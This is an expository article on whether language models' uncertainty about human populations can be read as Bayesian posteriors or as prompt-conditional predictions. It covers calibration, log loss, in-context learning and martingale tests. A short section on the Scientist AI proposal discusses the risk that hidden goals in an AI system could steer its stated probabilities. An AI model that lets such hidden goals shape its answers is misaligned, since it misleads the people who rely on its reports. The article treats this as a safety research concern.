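# Language Models as Posterior Estimators or Conditional Predictors: What Their Uncertainty About Human Populations Means

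## Posteriors, calibration and conditional predictions

Large language models are programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on them. People use these models to estimate facts about human populations, such as the share of adults who smoke, support a policy or score high on a personality test. Social scientists and health researchers have begun to do this where a survey would be slow or expensive. The estimates can come with a range, such as a 95% interval, and researchers disagree about what that range means.

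In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models 400 questions about population statistics. For one question, the models had to estimate the percentage of people from Germany who are extremely high in Conscientiousness, a standard personality trait, and give a 95% interval. Suppose, for illustration, that a model answers 20%, with an interval from 17.5% to 22.5%. This answer can be read as a posterior, the probability distribution a statistician holds after updating earlier beliefs on data. The interval then means that, given everything the model has learned about Germans, there is a 95% probability that the true share lies within it. The answer can also be read as a prediction conditional on the prompt, which is the model's guess, given that wording, at what a survey would find. In that case, only a comparison with surveys can show how often such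 intervals contain the true value.

The researchers ask the model for a "confidence interval" but analyse its reply as a "credible interval". A 95% credible interval contains the unknown quantity with probability 95%, given a prior and some data. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The reply consists of three numbers, with no sign that the model did either calculation.

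Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, argues that researchers should treat models as predictors of human responses "under specified conditioning" and not as sources of calibrated belief. Madden reasons that a model samples text from fixed weights and never updates a belief about the population, so intervals computed from its repeated answers can be misleadingly precise. Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEstimate*, instead asked models for probability distributions, took these as the models' prior beliefs, and updated them on real data by Bayes' rule.

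### What a language model computes

The unit of text for a language model is the token, usually a word or a piece of one. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives the usual definition of the model itself, a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which the chain rule breaks into steps:

P(x₁, …, x_L) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1})

At each step, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far. A separate sampling procedure then draws one token from that distribution and adds it to the text. *Heads or Tails* (2025) defines a language model as a next-token distribution paired with a sampling function.

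For the German question, the network might give the token "20" a probability of 0.5 and "15" a probability of 0.2, and the sampler might pick "20". The model then generates the lower bound in the same way, conditional on that "20", and then the upper bound. These are all probabilities of which text comes next, not the probability that the share of conscientious Germans falls in some range. Lowering the temperature, a setting that concentrates sampling on the most likely tokens, makes the replies agree more closely without adding any information about Germans.

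Sometimes, though, a next-token probability can naturally be read as a statement about people. In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) gave 17 models descriptions of individual respondents to a US census survey, such as a man aged 50, and asked whether the person's income was (A) below or (B) above $50,000. They took the probability that a model assigned to the token "B" as its prediction for people who fit the description. This is the simplest form of conditional predictor, since the model takes a description and returns a predicted response, and census records contain the real answers.

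The prompt can contain data as well as a description. In-context learning is when a model uses examples in the prompt to predict a new case without changing its weights. For example, a prompt could list ten survey respondents' answers, seven "yes" and three "no", and ask the model to predict an eleventh. Statisticians know how a Bayesian would use those ten answers, which gives a standard for judging the model's prediction.

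### Ten answers

Let θ be the share of the population that would say yes. A Bayesian analyst starts from a prior, a distribution that expresses what they believe about θ before seeing any data. The simplest choice is the uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. It is the Beta(1, 1) case of the Beta family, in which Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1).

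The probability of seven yes answers and three no answers is proportional to θ⁷(1−θ)³. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this likelihood, so the exponents add. *Bayesian inference on proportions*, course notes from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, shows that y successes in n trials turn a Beta(a, b) prior into a Beta(a+y, b+n−y) posterior. Here, a Beta(1, 1) prior becomes a Beta(8, 4) posterior with a mean of 8/12, or 0.67. The middle 95% of the posterior, called the 95% credible interval, runs from about 0.39 to 0.89.

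The prior matters a good deal with so little data. *Balance and Sequentiality in Bayesian Analyses*, a chapter of the textbook *Bayes Rules!*, uses a Beta(14,1) prior for an analyst who expects a high share. The same ten answers would give that analyst a Beta(21,4) posterior, with a mean of 0.84.

The posterior predictive distribution gives the probabilities for the next observation, here the eleventh respondent's answer, averaged over the posterior. For a yes/no answer, the probability of a yes is the posterior mean, 2/3.

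That 2/3 reflects two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, here about θ, and more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variation between individuals that would remain even if the analyst knew θ exactly. If a yes is scored as 1 and a no as 0, the variance of the next answer is 2/3 × 1/3, or 0.222. Of this, 0.017 (one thirteenth) comes from not knowing θ and the other 0.205 from differences between people. If the survey had found 70 yes answers in 100, the credible interval would shrink to about 0.60 to 0.78 and the epistemic part would fall to less than a hundredth of the total, while the aleatoric part would stay at about 0.21.

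Definitions of epistemic uncertainty differ. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers quantify uncertainty in language-model agents, considers a learner with two candidate models left, which predict opposite answers with certainty. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if defined as disagreement among the candidates, but close to zero if defined as the number of candidates remaining. For a population share, the definition in terms of θ is the useful one because the user asked about θ.

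Different posteriors can give the same next-answer probability. A second analyst with a full census, who knows that θ is exactly 2/3, would give the eleventh respondent the same 2/3 chance of saying yes as the survey analyst, whose interval for θ is half a unit wide. Their predictions differ only for sequences of answers. The census analyst puts the chance of two yeses in a row at 2/3 × 2/3, or 0.44. The survey analyst puts it at 8/12 × 9/13, or 0.46, because a first yes would be further evidence that θ is high. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) makes the general point that the distribution over θ can be identified from predictions of sequences but not from single-step predictions. So if a model continued the ten answers with a probability of exactly 2/3 on "yes", it would match the Bayesian prediction, but that probability alone would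 not give an interval for the population.

### Calibration, coverage, width and coherence

A good interval has several virtues, and they are easy to run together. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. In the notation of Cruz and colleagues, a score f(x) is calibrated over a population if, for every value r that it takes,

P(Y = 1 | f(x) = r) = r

Calibration requires that 30% of all the people who receive a score of 0.3 turn out to be yeses. It is always defined relative to a population. Suppose 20% of a country's adults smoke, and a forecaster assigns every adult a 0.20 probability of smoking. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help anyone tell smokers from non-smokers. The same forecast would be miscalibrated in a country where 35% of adults smoke.

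The corresponding idea for intervals is coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. 95% intervals should have coverage of 95%. Hobor and colleagues compute coverage by counting the questions on which the truth falls between the two bounds. They measure width as the distance between the bounds divided by the estimate, so an interval of 17.5 to 22.5 around 20 has a relative width of 0.25. A forecaster can get the right coverage without being informative. Answering "0% to 100%" on 95 questions and giving intervals that are certain to miss on the other five yields coverage of exactly 95%. Width therefore matters too, but it comes second to coverage, because narrow intervals that often miss the truth are overconfident. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) states the usual preference for the sharper of two forecasters once both are calibrated.

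Coherence, by contrast, doesn't depend on outcomes. A set of probabilities is coherent if its members are consistent with one another under the rules of probability. The classic test is a bet. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.7 and no rain a probability of 0.5 should be willing to pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and 50 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost $1.20 and always pay $1, so the buyer is certain to lose 20 cents. Coherence rules out sure losses like this but little else. According to *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026), a finite set of assessments is coherent if and only if it could have come from some prior, and the theory doesn't specify where that prior comes from.

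A posterior can follow Bayes' rule exactly and still be far from the truth if the prior is bad. Suppose an analyst starts from Beta(200,800), which puts the share of yeses near 20% with about as much confidence as a survey of a thousand people would justify. After seven yeses in ten answers, the posterior is Beta(207,803), with a 95% interval of roughly 0.18 to 0.23. If the real share is 0.60, it lies far outside that interval. A thousand further answers at 60% yes would raise the mean only to about 0.40.

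The coverage guarantee for Bayesian intervals is conditional. *Bayes is calibrated by construction*, part of the documentation for the statistics program Stan, shows that 90% posterior intervals contain the truth 90% of the time if the true value is drawn from the analyst's prior and the data follow the analyst's model. In practice, the true value may not come from that prior, and then the guarantee doesn't apply.

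### What a coherent forecaster must expect

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), A. P. Dawid proved a theorem about how someone with coherent probabilities sees their own calibration, but he was not happy with the result.

Each day, Dawid's forecaster sees whether it rained and gives a probability of rain for the next day. The forecasts can be tested on any set of days chosen by a rule that uses only what the forecaster knew the day before. If the set grows without limit, the difference between the proportion of those days on which it rained and the average forecast for them goes to zero with probability one, but this probability is the forecaster's own. A coherent forecaster must be certain that both its forecasts and its credible intervals will be well calibrated in the long run.

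The reason is easier to see in a simpler case, where the forecaster names a median each day for the next day's maximum temperature. Naming a median means giving a probability of one half to the real figure being higher, whatever has happened so far, so the forecaster must regard the results as tosses of a fair coin. If the real figure is higher on 80% of several thousand days, an onlooker would conclude that the forecasts are too low, but the forecaster must put the result down to astonishing luck. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) explains that a coherent Bayesian is certain of the prior, so evidence of miscalibration can teach something about the sequence but can never justify changing the method of inference.

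Dawid concluded from this that adjusting one's own sequential forecasts in light of a poor record is sensible but incoherent. Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with the paper, was less troubled because coherence does not guarantee accuracy. He pointed out that someone who is sure it will rain on all odd-numbered days and on no even-numbered ones is coherent, but will soon meet an event to which they gave probability zero. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, proved that any forecasting system fails even a crude calibration test on "typical" sequences of weather. "Typical" is used here in a topological sense that ignores how likely the sequences are, so the result does not predict a failure rate for real forecasters, and Belot grants that it poses no special problem for a pragmatic statistician.

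The theorem also depends on feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, report that when events are exchangeable (their order carries no information) and an assessor does not learn each outcome before judging the next event, the assessor expects to be well calibrated only if the events seem independent. A language model usually answers a batch of population questions without receiving the correct answer to one before the next. So even if the model were a coherent Bayesian, that alone would not be a reason to expect good coverage on the batch.

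Dawid thought the dilemma was harmless for a machine. Doctors who use a statistical system for diagnosis apply it tentatively while it seems to work, and modify or discard it when its predictions conflict with the facts. This involves no paradox, because nobody assumed the system was infallible. He thought people should treat their own probabilities the same way.

### What the confusion costs

A posterior can be used directly to make decisions and can be updated as new data arrive. Under Beta(8,4), the probability that a majority of the population would say yes is 0.89, so a council that wanted to be 80% sure before holding a referendum could go ahead. If ten more people answer and four say yes, the posterior becomes the new prior and the update gives Beta(12,10), the same result as using all twenty answers at once. These steps are only as good as the prior and the sampling, but both are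 stated explicitly, so anyone can dispute them.

Treating the model's "20, 17.5, 22.5" in the same way causes a problem because, as a prior, that interval is close to Beta(200,800), which gives the model's answer as much weight as a survey of a thousand Germans. A small real survey would then barely change the estimate. Renda and colleagues estimated that the priors they elicited from models were worth about five real observations.

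Under the predictive reading, the user first has to ask the same model questions with known answers, in the same format, and count how often its intervals contain the truth. Twenty independent questions can be enough to reveal serious miscalibration, because calibrated 95% intervals should miss about once, and the chance that they would miss ten or more times is below one in ten million. Hobor and colleagues found that the intervals they tested contained the truth between 9% and 44% of the time.

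## Whether a fixed network can compute a posterior

Madden's case against reading a model's outputs as posteriors has five premises:

- A language model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so a new prompt does not update anything.
- Repeated answers vary because of sampling settings such as temperature, not because new evidence has come in.
- The model has no explicit representation of uncertainty about the people it imitates.
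- Its predictions can depend on the order of the data, even when the order carries no information.
- Nobody can interpret whatever uncertainty the network holds internally.

Madden concludes that a model told to answer as a 30-year-old Midwestern farmer uses traces in its training text to imitate what such a person might say, rather than drawing an answer from the population of such farmers.

Researchers need experiments like those of Falck and colleagues to learn how much order matters, and measurements to learn how much of a network's internal uncertainty people can read. The points about weights, sampling and explicit uncertainty, by contrast, are broadly correct descriptions of how language models work. The remaining question is whether they imply that a model cannot compute a posterior.

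### Fixed weights, sampling and explicit uncertainty

Take the ten survey answers again, seven yes and three no. Under a uniform prior, the probability that the next respondent says yes, after y yeses in n answers, is

(y + 1) / (n + 2)

which gives 8/12 here. Three yeses in ten would have given 4/12. Nothing in the formula changes between the two surveys, since the 1 and the 2 are as fixed as a network's weights. All the updating happens on the way from the input to the output. A network with fixed weights could in principle do the same with data in its prompt. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) locates any such inference in the network's activations, the temporary values that it computes afresh for each prompt.

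A model with fixed weights can't carry information from one conversation to the next. Once the ten answers leave the prompt, the formula returns to its starting value of 1/2, and a model that answers 400 population questions in separate conversations learns nothing from the first 399. So Madden is right that the model doesn't revise a lasting belief about the population. But it can still compute a posterior from the answers in a prompt, even though it doesn't keep the result.

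The same formula shows that a predictor doesn't need to represent uncertainty explicitly. The formula contains neither the population share θ nor a posterior. The uncertainty shows up in how much the prediction changes when more data arrive. After seven yeses in ten, one more yes raises the prediction from 0.667 to 0.692. After 700 in 1,000, one more yes raises it by only 0.0003.

Madden's point about sampling is the most useful of the three, though as a warning against reading uncertainty from repeated answers. Suppose a model computes the Bayesian prediction of 2/3, and a researcher gives it the same prompt in 1,000 separate conversations. About 667 replies will be "yes", and the usual formula for a survey of 1,000 people gives a 95% interval of 0.64 to 0.70. The actual posterior interval, based on ten real answers, is 0.39 to 0.89. If the researcher then halves the temperature from 1 to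 0.5, the share of "yes" replies rises to 80%. So the spread of repeated answers would mislead even if the model were a perfect Bayesian. But the network produces the 2/3 before any sampling, so we can't tell from the argument whether that number came from a posterior.

### What log loss rewards

A person can write Bayes' rule into a formula, but it is less obvious why a network would compute anything similar. The best explanation is how developers train it.

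The standard penalty in training is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what came next. In a simple training game, a computer picks a share θ at random between 0 and 1 and generates eleven yes/no answers, each yes with probability θ. The network is shown ten of them and must give the probability that the eleventh is a yes. The computer repeats this millions of times, with a new θ each time, and never reveals θ. In the rounds where the ten visible answers contain seven yeses, the hidden answer is yes two thirds of the time. Nothing the network is shown helps it tell those rounds apart, so predicting 2/3 for all of them gives the lowest average log loss.

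The general argument is short. Let t be the task (here, the value of θ), p(t) the prior from which the computer draws it, D the visible data, y the hidden answer and q(y | D) the network's prediction. The expected loss is

L(q) = Σ_D p(D) × Σ_y p(y | D) × [−log q(y | D)]

For each D, the inner sum splits into two parts. One is the entropy of p(y | D), which measures how unpredictable the answer is and which the network can't affect. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when q(y | D) = p(y | D) for every D that can occur. If the answers are independent once the task is known, then

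p(y | D) = Σ_t p(y | t) × p(t | D)

This is the posterior predictive distribution, with each task weighted by its posterior probability.

With little data, the penalty for overconfidence is large. After three yeses in three answers, the posterior predictive is 4/5, with an expected loss of 0.50. A network that predicted 0.95 would have an expected loss of 0.64. One that copied the observed share and predicted 1 would have an infinite loss whenever the next answer was "no", which would happen in a fifth of such rounds. *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026) proves that the posterior predictive also has the lowest possible expected log loss when networks predict cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to a local rule.

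This only establishes where the loss is lowest. A real network may be too small to represent the posterior predictive, or training may stop before reaching it. The loss is also an average over the prior, so kinds of data sets that are rare in training have little influence on the network, and kinds that never appear have none.

### Networks trained on a known prior

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced prior-data fitted networks, which are built around this result. The user needs only a prior from which a computer can draw artificial data sets. In each training step, the computer draws a data set, hides some of the labels and adjusts the network to predict them with less log loss. After training, the weights stay fixed. The user feeds in a real data set and a new case, and a single pass through the network gives a probability distribution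 for that case's label.

Müller and colleagues trained such a network on Gaussian processes, a family of distributions over curves for which the exact posterior predictive can be calculated. The network's means and intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. The match held for data sets of up to 2,000 examples and improved with more training. They then made the smoothness and scale of the curves unknown as well, so that no exact formula existed. Their network came closer to the right predictions than two standard approximations, and ran more than 200 times faster than one and at least 1,000 times faster than the other. *Universal priors* (2026) compared a pretrained transformer (the type of network behind language models) with an exact Bayes estimator, on problems simple enough to compute both, and found them very close.

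The result from Müller and colleagues refutes the argument that a network cannot, in principle, be Bayesian because its weights are fixed. But they had two advantages that nobody has with a language model. They chose the prior and could draw unlimited samples from it, whereas nobody specified a language model's prior. They also removed the transformer's positional encodings, which mark where each input appears, so the order of the data could not affect the prediction. Language models need that information because word order matters in text.

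### From tasks to documents

People who see language models as approximately Bayesian think that pretraining works the same way on a far larger scale, with documents in place of artificial data sets. *Everything Is Prediction* describes next-token training under log loss as a learned form of Bayesian prediction, though it acknowledges that real models only partly pass the tests of order and coherence. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* adds that such training should produce in-context learning, since a Bayesian predictor is by definition the one that adapts fastest, on average, to tasks from its training mixture.

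Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, worked out how this might happen with text. In their account, each document has a latent concept, an unstated theme or format that shapes everything in it. A short biography, for instance, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the words so far. Now suppose the prompt is a list: Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was. The model can infer the concept that the examples share and continue with "Polish". In symbols, the prediction is an average over concepts:

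p(output | prompt) = Σ_concept p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

With each further example, the wrong concepts lose weight. If every example is half as likely under a wrong concept as under the right one, ten examples reduce the wrong concept's relative weight by a factor of 1,024. Such prompts don't read like ordinary text, though. A biography rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and each jump makes the evidence about the concept less clear. Xie and colleagues proved that the most likely answer still becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows, as long as the evidence within the examples outweighs the error from the jumps.

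The proof assumes that the model has fitted its training distribution exactly, and it concerns the single most likely answer. A model could satisfy its conclusion and still assign badly wrong probabilities to that answer, so we can't conclude much about intervals from it.

They also trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. In-context learning worked, and it improved with more and longer examples. It failed when the training text had only one concept, and again when the prompts came from concepts outside the five. Shuffling the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%. (Part of that may be legitimate, since word order carries information in these documents and an ideal predictor of them could be somewhat sensitive to it too.)

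The loss figures are a reason not to rely too heavily on the log-loss argument. Two transformers, with 12 and 16 layers, had the same loss of 1.33 on held-out text, but got 81% and 85% of the in-context answers right. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a slightly worse loss of 1.35 and got 96% right. The theorem applies at the exact minimum, and networks whose average loss is close to it can still differ a good deal in how they use examples in a prompt.

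### Which prior the network ends up with

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, trained transformers on sequences of inputs and outputs from many families of mathematical functions and compared the predictions with exact Bayesian ones where these could be computed. In one experiment, the functions were linear and their coefficients came from a mixture of two clusters. The network's errors matched those of the exact Bayesian predictor for the mixture almost perfectly at every prompt length. In other experiments, when the prompt contained few examples, the networks' predictions leaned towards smoother or more jagged functions, depending on which had been more common in training. But the networks were trained on squared error, which rewards only getting the posterior mean right, so the experiments do not test whether a network gets the posterior's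 spread right.

Madden draws on another finding by Panwar and colleagues, which they call forgetting. They trained networks on fixed collections of noisy linear problems, ranging in size from two problems to about a million. Networks trained on between 128 and 2,048 problems at first did as well on new problems as a Bayesian whose prior covers all linear problems of that kind. With further training, they got worse on new problems and moved towards the solution that suits only the training collection. Madden describes this as a model that generalises like a Bayesian and then reverts to memorising, and infers that being Bayesian depends on the training environment.

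The inference is sound, but the description needs correcting because the memorised solution is also Bayesian. The two solutions differ in their priors, and the memorised one is the posterior mean under a prior that puts all its probability on problems in the training collection.

A survey example shows how much the prior can matter. Suppose a network was trained on only three populations, equally often, with yes shares of 20%, 50% and 90%. A new survey finds 70 yeses in 100 answers. Under a uniform prior over all shares, the prediction for the next answer is 0.70. Under the three-population prior it is 0.50, because 70 yeses are over a thousand times more likely with a share of 50% than with 90%, and far less likely still with 20%. Using 0.50 as an estimate for the new population would be 20 points off.

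In the experiments, networks trained on up to 64 problems ended up close to the memorised solution, and those trained on 4,096 or more stayed close to the general one. Networks trained on numbers in between ended up between the two solutions, matching neither. So a network's behaviour may correspond to a broad prior, a narrow one or no prior that anyone can write down, depending on how varied the training data is and how long training lasts. Users of a commercial language model usually don't know either in any detail.

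### A posterior over text

Even under these favorable assumptions, the Bayesian reading has a problem. Panwar and colleagues write that an ideal language model with unlimited data and computation would sample from its pretraining distribution, conditioned on the prompt. That distribution is over text, so even a perfect learner would have a posterior predictive over what gets written next, while a social scientist wants to know what people think or do. Madden touches on this problem in asking how accurately language represents lived reality. It seems a better objection than the one about fixed weights, because improved training would not remove it.

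Some invented numbers show the size of the gap. Group A makes up 20% of a country and group B the other 80%. A policy has the support of 70% of A and 30% of B, so the share of the whole population in favour is

0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38

But members of A write far more, and 80% of all posts about the policy are theirs. If people within each group post equally often, the share of posts in favour is

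0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

An ideal learner that has read a million of these posts will give a probability of 0.62 that the next one is in favour, with a posterior interval of about 0.619 to 0.621 for the share of posts in favour. That interval is correct for the posts, but as an estimate of the population's share it is precise and wrong by 24 points. A hundred million posts would make the interval ten times narrower but leave it centred around 62%.

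The obvious remedy is to name the group in the prompt, but this works only if the people in each group who write resemble those who don't. If they do, a learner asked to continue a post by a member of A would give 0.70, and for B it would give 0.30. Weighting these by the census shares recovers 0.38. Now suppose that in group B, supporters of the policy post three times as often as opponents. Then 56% of B's posts are in favour, and the reweighted estimate is 59%, hardly better than before. Survey researchers have the same problem when the people who answer differ from those who don't, but they at least know whom they tried to reach.

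The gap isn't always this bad. Training text also includes survey reports, and a prompt can be the start of one, such as "A national poll found that the share in favour was". If pollsters had measured 38% and newspapers had printed it often, an ideal learner would probably answer 38%. That answer is a prediction of the figure in a poll report, and its accuracy depends on whether anybody ran the poll, how long ago and how well. For a question that nobody has asked in a survey, the learner has to rely on other text.

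After pretraining, developers tune chatbots to follow instructions and to give answers that people rate highly. Madden calls this tuning "behavioral alignment and not statistical correction". The log-loss argument doesn't cover training on human ratings, so it doesn't show that even an ideal chatbot would hold a posterior predictive over text.

### Teaching models to update

If ordinary training doesn't aim at the posterior people want, researchers can train a model for it directly. Qiu, Sha and colleagues at Google tried this in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), using a task in which a model recommends flights.

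A simulated user has hidden preferences about departure time, duration, number of stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. There are 624 possible sets of preferences, few enough for a program called the Bayesian Assistant to apply Bayes' rule exactly. It starts by treating all 624 as equally likely and reweights them after every choice. After five rounds, it picked the right flight from new sets of three 81% of the time. Even the exact calculation falls short of 100% because five choices don't fully reveal what a user wants.

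Eight language models with no special training ended with accuracy between 37% and 58%, where guessing would give 33%, and most of them hardly improved after the first round. Asking them to reason step by step, or giving them 30 rounds, didn't help meaningfully. Human participants, who dealt with 48 of the simulated users, improved from 39% to 47%. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) says that models without special training often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everybody wants the cheapest flight.

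Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three of the smaller models in two ways. In oracle teaching, the model learned to imitate an assistant that always recommended the flight the user wanted. In Bayesian teaching, it learned to imitate the Bayesian Assistant, including its mistakes. The table gives accuracy after the first and fifth rounds.

| Model | Untrained | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
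|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

The log-loss argument suggests why training on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses, which are sometimes wrong, works better than training on the oracle's correct answers. With unlimited examples, a model trained on the correct answers should also learn the posterior predictive, and so make much the same recommendations. But there were only ten training conversations per user, and in the early rounds the oracle's answer depends on preferences that the model cannot know. The Bayesian Assistant's guess depends only on the conversation, so it is a much less noisy training target.

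The taught models' accuracy rose by 13 to 19 points over the five rounds as evidence accumulated in the prompt, even though their weights did not change. The training also carried over to other tasks. With hotels in place of flights, the taught models reached 59 to 66% accuracy, compared with 36 to 41% for the untrained versions, and they did better in a simulated online shop with real products.

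Results were more mixed when the users were 500 human participants. Untrained models did well from the first round, apparently because human preferences are easy to guess, but did not improve after that. The taught models did improve, and they beat the exact Bayesian Assistant, which assumes that people choose consistently.

The experiment measures how often the model picks the right flight. A model can pick well even when its probabilities are badly calibrated, and nobody has shown that Bayesian teaching improves intervals for population shares. The researchers also knew the full list of possible users and supplied the prior. No such list exists for the share of Germans who are highly conscientious, although one could imagine training a model on thousands of past surveys.

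### Scientist AI

LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025, has a more ambitious plan. The plan's main purpose is safety. LawZero hopes that a system built only to predict honestly would not acquire goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the Predictor, the central part of a design called Scientist AI. The Predictor's training should lead it to the Bayesian posterior over statements about the world.

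Under this proposal, a separate process would turn most sources into records of who said what before training. "The policy is popular" would become "this author wrote, on this date, that the policy is popular". Whether the policy really is popular becomes a latent variable, which the Predictor must infer as one possible explanation of why the author wrote the statement. A user could then ask for the probability that the statement is true, not just the probability that somebody would write it.

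In the example with two groups, this would help only partly, because posts alone can't distinguish a population with 62% support in which everyone writes equally often from one with 38% support and a talkative minority. Both fit equally well with 62% of posts favouring the policy. If the data also showed which group each author belonged to, how large the groups are and who stays silent, a posterior could settle near 38%. Without that information, the correct posterior for public support would be wide, but it would at least reflect the uncertainty better than a range of 61.9 to 62.1%.

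The design requires a training objective whose only minimum is the posterior. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the original proposal, explains that there should be only one minimum because hidden goals could otherwise influence which of several equally good probabilities the network gives. A question can have several equally good answers when it is conditioned on something impossible, since the conditional probability is then zero divided by zero and any value is acceptable.

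The objective also penalises probabilities that are inconsistent with one another, though consistent probabilities can still be wrong. Some current models are fairly close to consistent without this objective. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) asked seven models for the probability of an event, both directly and as component probabilities that should combine to the same number. The two results differed by less than two percentage points on average for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, though other models did worse. *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (Betz and Richardson, 2023) found that much smaller models became more coherent after training on text they had generated.

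So far, Scientist AI is a mathematical framework with no reported results from a trained Predictor. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the Predictor approaches the posterior given enough computation. They specify what the process for rewriting sources must achieve but give no algorithm for it. They also assume that facts will usually explain what people write better than other explanations do, which they say needs empirical testing. They accept that the posterior can be wrong if the prior is bad or there is too little data. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* described the system as still under construction.

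## Tests of whether predictions drift or depend on order

A trained network could, in principle, predict like a Bayesian. To test whether a particular language model does, researchers give it data whose order doesn't matter, such as coin flips or the answers of randomly chosen respondents, and check whether its predictions have properties that any Bayesian's predictions would have.

### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

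A predictor treats data as exchangeable if it gives a sequence the same probability in every order. The formula (y + 1) / (n + 2) passes this test because the probability of a sequence depends only on how many of each answer it contains. For three respondents, it gives "yes, yes, no" a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12, and "no, yes, yes" a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2, also 1/12. The answers aren't independent, though, since a first yes raises the probability of a second from 1/2 to 2/3.

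Bruno de Finetti proved that if a predictor treats an endless sequence of yes/no answers as exchangeable, its predictions are identical to those of somebody who believes in a fixed but unknown population share θ, holds a prior over θ and updates it by Bayes' rule. The predictor doesn't have to contain anything that looks like a prior. So if a language model's predictions were exchangeable, it would be fair to say that the model has an implicit posterior, though the prior behind it could still be a bad one.

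Checking every order is rarely practical. Seven yeses and three noes can be arranged in 120 orders, and 70 yeses and 30 noes in more than 10²⁵. Researchers therefore often test a simpler property that every exchangeable predictor must have.

### The martingale property

The simpler property is the martingale property: a predictor's forecast must not change, on average, when it first generates further data from its own predictions. In symbols, for any number of steps k,

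P(answer n+1 is yes | first n answers) = P(answer n+k is yes | first n answers)

The idea is that if you know which way your forecast is about to move, you should have moved it already.

After seven yeses in ten answers, the uniform-prior forecast for answer 11 is 8/12. To forecast answer 12 without seeing answer 11, the predictor has to consider both possibilities. If answer 11 is a yes, the forecast rises to 9/13, and if it is a no, the forecast falls to 8/13. The average is

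2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13 = 26/39 = 2/3

so the forecast for answer 12 is the same as for answer 11.

Now take a predictor that also starts at 2/3 but moves to 0.80 after a yes and to 0.60 after a no. Its average is

2/3 × 0.80 + 1/3 × 0.60 = 0.73

Simulating one more respondent has raised the model's probability of a yes by almost seven percentage points. Anyone who can see a model's next-token probabilities can run this one-step check with three prompts: the ten answers alone, the ten followed by a yes, and the ten followed by a no.

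The second predictor doesn't break any rule of probability, and its forecasts would make sense if later respondents really were more likely to say yes. But they don't make sense for people picked at random from one population, because who comes eleventh and who comes twelfth is arbitrary.

Falck and colleagues illustrate the danger with a trial of a headache drug. After 50 of 100 patients, the company asks a language model to generate the other 50, one at a time, and uses the completed data to decide whether to continue. If the model's predictions drift upwards as it generates patients, the drug will look better than the real data suggest, even though no more patients have taken it. They call this kind of drift "introspective hallucination".

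If a predictor passes the test, the sequences it generates can reveal its posterior, which answers from separate conversations can't do. For example, the uniform-prior formula can generate thousands of further answers, with each one fed back in before it predicts the next. The final share of yeses might be 0.80 in a run with more early yeses and 0.50 in a run with more early noes. Over many runs, the final shares follow the Beta(8,4) posterior, with 95% of them between about 0.39 and 0.89. This distribution is called a martingale posterior. Being able to recover it is the best reason to care whether language models drift, because without drift researchers could at least work out a model's implicit beliefs about a population.

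### Coin flips, bell curves and patients

The experiments by Falck and colleagues date from 2024 and used models that developers have long since replaced: Llama 2, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. There were three kinds of data:

- **Coin flips**, with a true chance of a 1 of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7.
- **Numbers from a bell curve** (a Gaussian distribution) with a variance of 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1.
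- **Records of imaginary patients** in words, each with or without a fever and with or without a disease. The chance of the disease was 70% with a fever and 30% without.

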